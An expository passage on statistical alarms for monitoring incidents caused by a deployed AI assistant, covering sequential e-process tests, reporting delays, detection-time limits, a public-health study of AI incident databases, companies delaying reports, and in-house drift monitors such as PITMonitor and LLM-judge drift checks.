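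The provisional and confirmed scores each trigger an alarm at 20. When the provisional score reaches 20, investigators check all open reports at once. The company faces no penalty at this stage, because false reports can trigger this alarm. When the confirmed score reaches 20, the regulator opens a formal inquiry, and the company must show why the assistant should keep its current permissions. The 5% guarantee applies to this second alarm, as long as investigators uphold no false reports.

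### Fifteen weeks of reports

The following series is invented. In week six, the company files a batch of five reports about incidents from the first five weeks. In week nine, it withdraws two reports that investigators found to be mistaken. From week ten, the definition of an incident also covers smaller losses.

| Week | Reports filed | Of these, under original definition | Withdrawn | Total counted | Expected at limit | Provisional score | Confirmed score |
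|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.61 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.74 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.89 | – |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 3.5 | 15.5 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 4.0 | 37.5 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
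| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 5.5 | 16.7 | 9.4 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 6.0 | 40.6 | 5.7 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 6.5 | 49.3 | 13.8 |
| 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 7.0 | 29.9 | 16.7 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 7.5 | 36.2 | 40.6 |

The late batch multiplies the provisional score by about 19 in a single week but does not raise an alarm. With an assumed average delay of four weeks, the expected count by then would have been only 1.4 reports and the score would have been 60. Part of that score would have come from the company clearing its backlog faster than assumed.

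In week eight, the provisional score passes 20 and investigators check the open reports. They find two false ones, one from the batch and one from week eight. Withdrawing them divides the score by four, and the quiet week reduces it further, to 5.7. The company has faced no penalty, and the confirmed score never included the two false reports.

Only two of the three reports in week ten meet the original definition, so the score is 13.8. If the regulator had counted all three under the new definition, the score would have been 27.6, which would have triggered an alarm.

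The provisional score passes 20 again in week twelve and stays above it. By week fifteen, investigators have upheld all 14 reports that were still on file at the end of week twelve. The limit allowed for six incidents over those twelve weeks. The confirmed score is 40.6, so the formal inquiry begins. The score would still be 20.3 if investigators later overturned one of the 14 reports, but it would fall below 20 if they overturned two. The estimated rate is about 1.2 incidents a week, though with only 14 incidents the true rate could easily be quite different.

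### How soon an alarm can come

No choice of bet can make detection as fast as a regulator might like. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a lower limit for all tests whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. The average number of observations before an alarm is at least

log(1/α) / KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per observation between the true distribution and the closest one that the null hypothesis allows. The proof assumes independent observations with the same distribution, which weekly counts are if neither use nor risk changes.

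For incident counts, the closest permitted rate is the limit itself. If the true rate is k times the limit, the divergence is k · log k − (k − 1) for each incident expected at the limit, so a doubled rate gives 2 log 2 − 1 = 0.386. Since log 20 is about 3.0, an alarm then takes at least 15.5 weeks on average, the time in which 7.8 incidents would be expected at the limit. At the doubled rate, 15 or 16 incidents happen in that time. The bet on a doubled rate needs nearly 17 weeks on average, so a better test could save the regulator little more than a week.

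The next table gives this lower limit for other rates. The last column shows how long the bet on a doubled rate takes if incidents arrive at an even pace.

| True rate | Expected incidents at the limit | Actual incidents | Shortest average time | Time with the bet on a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the limit | 619 | 681 | 24 years | May never detect it |
| 1.5 times | 27.7 | 42 | 55 weeks | 151 weeks |
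| 2 times | 7.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 weeks | 15.5 weeks |
| 3 times | 2.3 | 7 | 4.6 weeks | 5.6 weeks |
| 5 times | 0.7 | 3.7 | 1.5 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| 10 times | 0.2 | 2.1 | 3 days | 1 week |

A regulator that requires a monitor to detect a 10% rise from serious incidents alone is therefore asking for something impossible within a product's lifetime. Detection takes even longer when the increase is small and its size is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues show that, for at least some sequence of true rates approaching the limit, the average time any such test needs grows slightly faster than 1/KL, by a factor of log log(1/KL).

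When incidents occur at ten times the limit, a bet designed for that rate needs only about two of them to raise the alarm. Two within the first two and a half days are enough, as are three within six days. The regulator can get most of this speed by betting 50 cents on a doubled rate and 50 cents on a tenfold rate. Each half then has to grow fortyfold to raise the alarm on its own, so detection takes about 19 weeks instead of 15.5 for a doubled rate, and just under four days instead of three for a tenfold rate. The delay is worth accepting for a new product, because nobody has seen its worst failures yet.

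Reporting delay slows detection proportionally more when the increase is larger. With an average delay of eight weeks and a correction for it, a doubled rate takes 23 weeks to detect, as before, instead of 15.5 without delay. A tenfold rate takes 19 days instead of three. The regulator still needs only about two reports, but almost 14 incidents have happened by the time it has them.

The monitor in the example does not correct for delay, because the company could clear its backlog at any time. Without a correction, each week of average delay adds about 3.6 weeks to the time it takes to detect a doubled rate. With an average delay of eight weeks, detection takes the same 44 weeks as before, plus three for confirmation. The regulator can recover some of this time if every report includes the date of the incident. Whenever it confirms a report, it recalculates the score for each past week, including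 late reports of incidents up to that week, and raises the alarm if any of these scores reaches 20. None of them can exceed the score that complete data would have given for the same week, so the 5% bound covers them all together. This reduces the 44 weeks to about 33.

### A public count of self-driving car incidents

Outsiders usually have no access to company reports and depend on public databases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tested how informative such a database is for autonomous vehicles, which are also covered by mandatory reports. From July 2014 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database listed 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, described in 565 media reports. The average delay between incident and report was 170 days, and 57% of the 128 months had no incidents. At this average rate, a monitor with its limit set at the average would need about 13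 months to detect a doubling, even if reports arrived promptly.

The average of 170 days is also misleading, because the fitted delay curve implies that half of the reports arrive within about 17 days, while roughly one in eight takes more than a year. If reports of the assistant's incidents followed this curve, the regulator would need about 23 weeks to detect a doubled rate if it corrected for delay, and 61 weeks if it did not.

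The study adapts the phases that health agencies use for epidemics. Its six phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". A rule assigns each month to a phase based on that month's number of incidents and the recent trend. The study applies the rule to the database and, separately, to the collision reports that companies testing autonomous vehicles must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days.

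The two sources had little in common. The correlation between their monthly counts was 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months raised it to at most 0.20. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. (The study puts the overlap at 85 months, but its own dates, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74, so the exact figures need some caution.)

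After the robotaxi company Cruise was suspended in October 2023, its collisions in the mandatory data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Incidents in the public database rose slightly over the next six months, though by no more than chance could explain, so an automatic trigger on the public count would have missed the largest change in the industry that year.

Monthly counts of incidents, dated by when they happened, had a variance only 1.2 times the mean, close to the ratio of 1 that the Poisson model predicts. For counts of media reports, the variance was more than 12 times the mean. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while the cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. Incidents per mile appeared to fall, but the trend was not statistically significant, and some of the incidents happened in other states.

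The study concludes that experts who know the technology should declare the phase, using the counts as one input. Its evidence for this is weaker than its evidence against automatic triggers, because it did not convene a panel and only showed how an expert might reason from the public database alone. It excluded Tesla, whose cars had human supervisors, and searched the remaining reports for signs of new deployments, picking out Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's first appearance in the data in 2022 and its exit in 2023. This was not a blind test, since the study had also analyzed the mandatory record. It also assumed that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, which leaves only the number of miles to explain a change in incidents, so this reasoning can date an expansion but cannot detect a rise in risk per mile.

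A second case, on deepfakes, had no mandatory record for comparison. The researchers measured exposure by the popularity of eight software tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting 296 incidents for exposure and media attention, they dated a lasting rise to March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged. Their rule labeled the following period "endemic and mitigated", but they changed this to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk at a structural level. The override was reasonable, but it made a label with consequences for policy depend on the researchers' judgment rather than the data.

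### Alarms, panels and investigations

The detection times above are one reason to distrust statistical alarms. A method that needs 16 serious incidents to detect a doubling of the incident rate does little to protect the victims of the first 15, and it doesn't identify the cause. The main argument for an alarm is that the regulator commits to it in advance. Anyone with the data can recalculate the score, and a company cannot talk the regulator out of a result by finding something unusual about each incident. Unlike the other approaches, an alarm also has a known bound on its error rate, in this case 5%.

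An expert panel can use information that a score leaves out, such as a new product launch or a journalist's sudden interest in a subject. But nobody has measured how often such panels are wrong about AI incidents. A panel that meets every month also faces the problem of repeated looks, because a chance run of incidents will eventually resemble a trend. The press can also spread a panel's declarations widely. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes a blog post in which the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "now a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". One remedy is for panels to publish numerical forecasts, such as the probability of more than ten serious incidents in the next quarter, and to have these scored with the sequential tests that economists have tried on inflation forecasts.

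The third approach is to investigate every serious case without waiting for a statistically significant number, as aviation regulators do with crashes. For the assistant, that means 26 investigations a year at the limit and 52 at double the limit, which a small team could manage. The first investigation may find a fault that affects every user, long before any score could reach 20.

Investigating each incident can still miss that incidents are happening too often. If 16 occur in a period when the limit was eight, each may have a different cause and look like bad luck. Investigating every incident also becomes harder as the definition of an incident widens. Sidhu and colleagues note that reporting every incident, however minor, would burden both companies and authorities, especially if staff have to read each report. They also cite the concern that harms that look trivial individually can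 be severe in total. If AI systems give a million slightly wrong answers about medicine doses, a regulator can count the errors in a sample even though nobody can investigate each one.

At the scale of this example, the regulator should investigate every serious case, since the confirmed score requires the results anyway. The alarm is then needed only to show when there are too many cases. Experts are most useful before the data arrive, when someone has to choose the limit, judge how far usage could plausibly have grown, or decide whether two definitions are comparable. If they later disagree with an alarm, they should publish their reasons alongside the score without changing it.

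### When the company chooses what to file, and when

The delays considered so far were accidental, but a company that knows the alarm rule can also delay reports on purpose to avoid an alarm. The number of reports needed for an alarm is about 4.3 plus 0.72 for each week of monitoring. A company with twice the allowed rate has one incident a week. If it keeps its total just below the number needed for an alarm and withholds the rest, the score for the current week never reaches the alarm threshold of 20. After a year, it has filed 41 reports and withheld 11. If it files them in order, none is more than about 11 weeks late, so the company appears prompt compared with the public database, where the average delay is 170 days.

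Deadlines limit how long holding back reports can delay an alarm, but they do not prevent the delay. Under a strict 15-day deadline, holding every report until the last day postpones the alarm from 15.5 weeks to about 23. If past weeks are recalculated by date of incident, the alarm comes after less than 18 weeks, because the held reports then count toward the weeks in which the harm occurred.

With this rule, the company can't hide a doubled rate forever just by reporting late. It would have to conceal about 28% of its incidents permanently, and concealment is easier to prove than slowness. If hospitals, courts or users tell the regulator about ten incidents, and each had the same 28% chance of being concealed, the probability that all ten are on file is only 4%. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends public support for independent databases, partly to cross-check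 what companies report. But media-based databases favor dramatic cases, which a company is least likely to conceal, so a random audit of the company's support tickets would be a harder test.

The company can also influence the expected count. If it starts counting each step of a task as a separate task, reported exposure may double without any change in use, and a doubling of the true incident rate would then look normal. The regulator therefore has to define a task as carefully as it defines an incident. A company may also hold reports until a narrower definition takes effect. To prevent this, the regulator should apply the definition in force on the date of the incident, whatever the date of the report.

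None of these tactics can make the confirmed alarm go off falsely, since each one lowers the count or raises the expected number. But they delay real alarms and favor dishonest companies over honest ones. No choice of alarm line will help if companies are worse off reporting an incident than hiding it. Penalties should therefore attach to incidents that a company knew about and did not report, and a high count should lead to an inquiry instead of an automatic fine. The public-health study proposes legal protection for disclosure, credit for companies that voluntarily report near misses, and deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

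### Monitoring inside the company

A developer has much better data than a regulator. It knows how many tasks its model has carried out, and it can check a sample of them for failures that are far more common than incidents leading to hospital treatment. Suppose it checks 10,000 tasks a day and allows one failure in 1,000. The limit is then ten failures a day, and the 7.8 expected events needed to detect a doubling take about 19 hours instead of 15.5 weeks. A rise in these smaller failures can warn a developer months before there are enough serious incidents to trigger an alarm.

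*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a monitor meant to detect only harmful changes, because a model's inputs change all the time, often without consequences. Podkopaev and Ramdas measure the model's average error before release and calculate an upper confidence bound for it. After release, they keep an anytime-valid lower bound on the average error so far. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance chosen beforehand. The correct answers may arrive late and in batches. In one test, they fed distorted images to a network trained on clean handwritten digits. Only one distortion, which moved and reshaped the digit slightly, consistently pushed the error past the tolerance, although it was arguably the mildest to a human eye.

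Correct answers, or labels, are expensive when people have to supply them. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tests for a rise in estimated errors instead. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that this requires assumptions about the model that are hard to check. They combine many labels from another AI model with a few human labels, which they use to correct that model's bias. In a test on a language model answering questions, they made the questions harder from step 200, and the error passed the tolerated level at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. The gain is modest, but it grew when a stronger model supplied the labels. Most of their tests allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, so a developer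 who wants 5% will wait longer for an alarm.

PITMonitor, which Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, introduces, checks a different property: whether the probabilities that a model states remain as reliable as they were. For each outcome, it records the probability that the model had given to a result at or below the actual one. As long as the model's reliability is stable, each new value is equally likely to take any rank among the values so far. PITMonitor converts the rank into a number between 0 and 1 and bets that new numbers will fall where earlier ones clustered. It also starts a new bet at every observation, with stakes that shrink so that they total one dollar, as in the regulator's weekly bets on a recent rise. If e is the latest payoff and w the new stake, the capital follows

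M(new) = e · (M(old) + w),

and an alarm line at 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%.

Farran simulated 10,000 data streams for each of three kinds of change, with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small region of the inputs and spread. ADWIN, an older detector, had fewer false alarms (0.9%) and shorter delays (27, 27 and 115 observations). But ADWIN bounds false alarms only within a single window of data, so its false alarm rate could rise over a longer stream, and 2,500 stable observations are too few to show whether it does.

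PITMonitor detects changes in reliability, so a model that has been consistently unreliable since its first day never violates the null hypothesis, and one that becomes more reliable can set off an alarm. A developer with an absolute limit on failures therefore needs a separate test for it. A long stable period also makes a later change harder to detect, as it does for a single e-process. PITMonitor may miss the change entirely, because the record against which it ranks new observations gradually fills with observations from after the change.

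Inside a company, the equivalent of a new reporting rule is often a software update. Many developers have a language model, called a judge, score each conversation, and they treat a falling average score as a sign of a worse product, although a change in the judge can also lower the score. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two explanations with a fixed set of old conversations that people have already scored. The current judge rescores these conversations at regular intervals, and a second e-process tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. The product can't affect conversations already in the set, so a change in the gap must come from the judge.

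Li tested this method on two real changes to the judge. When the judge's provider moved to a new version, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When the judge received stricter instructions, which also lowered the product's apparent quality, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. Repeating a 5% significance test on a moving window, a common industry practice, raised false alarms in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

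If both e-processes raise an alarm at about the same time, Li's rule attributes the alarms to the judge, since a changed judge makes the product's scores unreliable. A real fault that reaches users in the same week the judge changes could therefore go unnoticed. Developers can avoid this by not updating the product and the judge at the same time, or by running the old judge alongside the new one for a few weeks.
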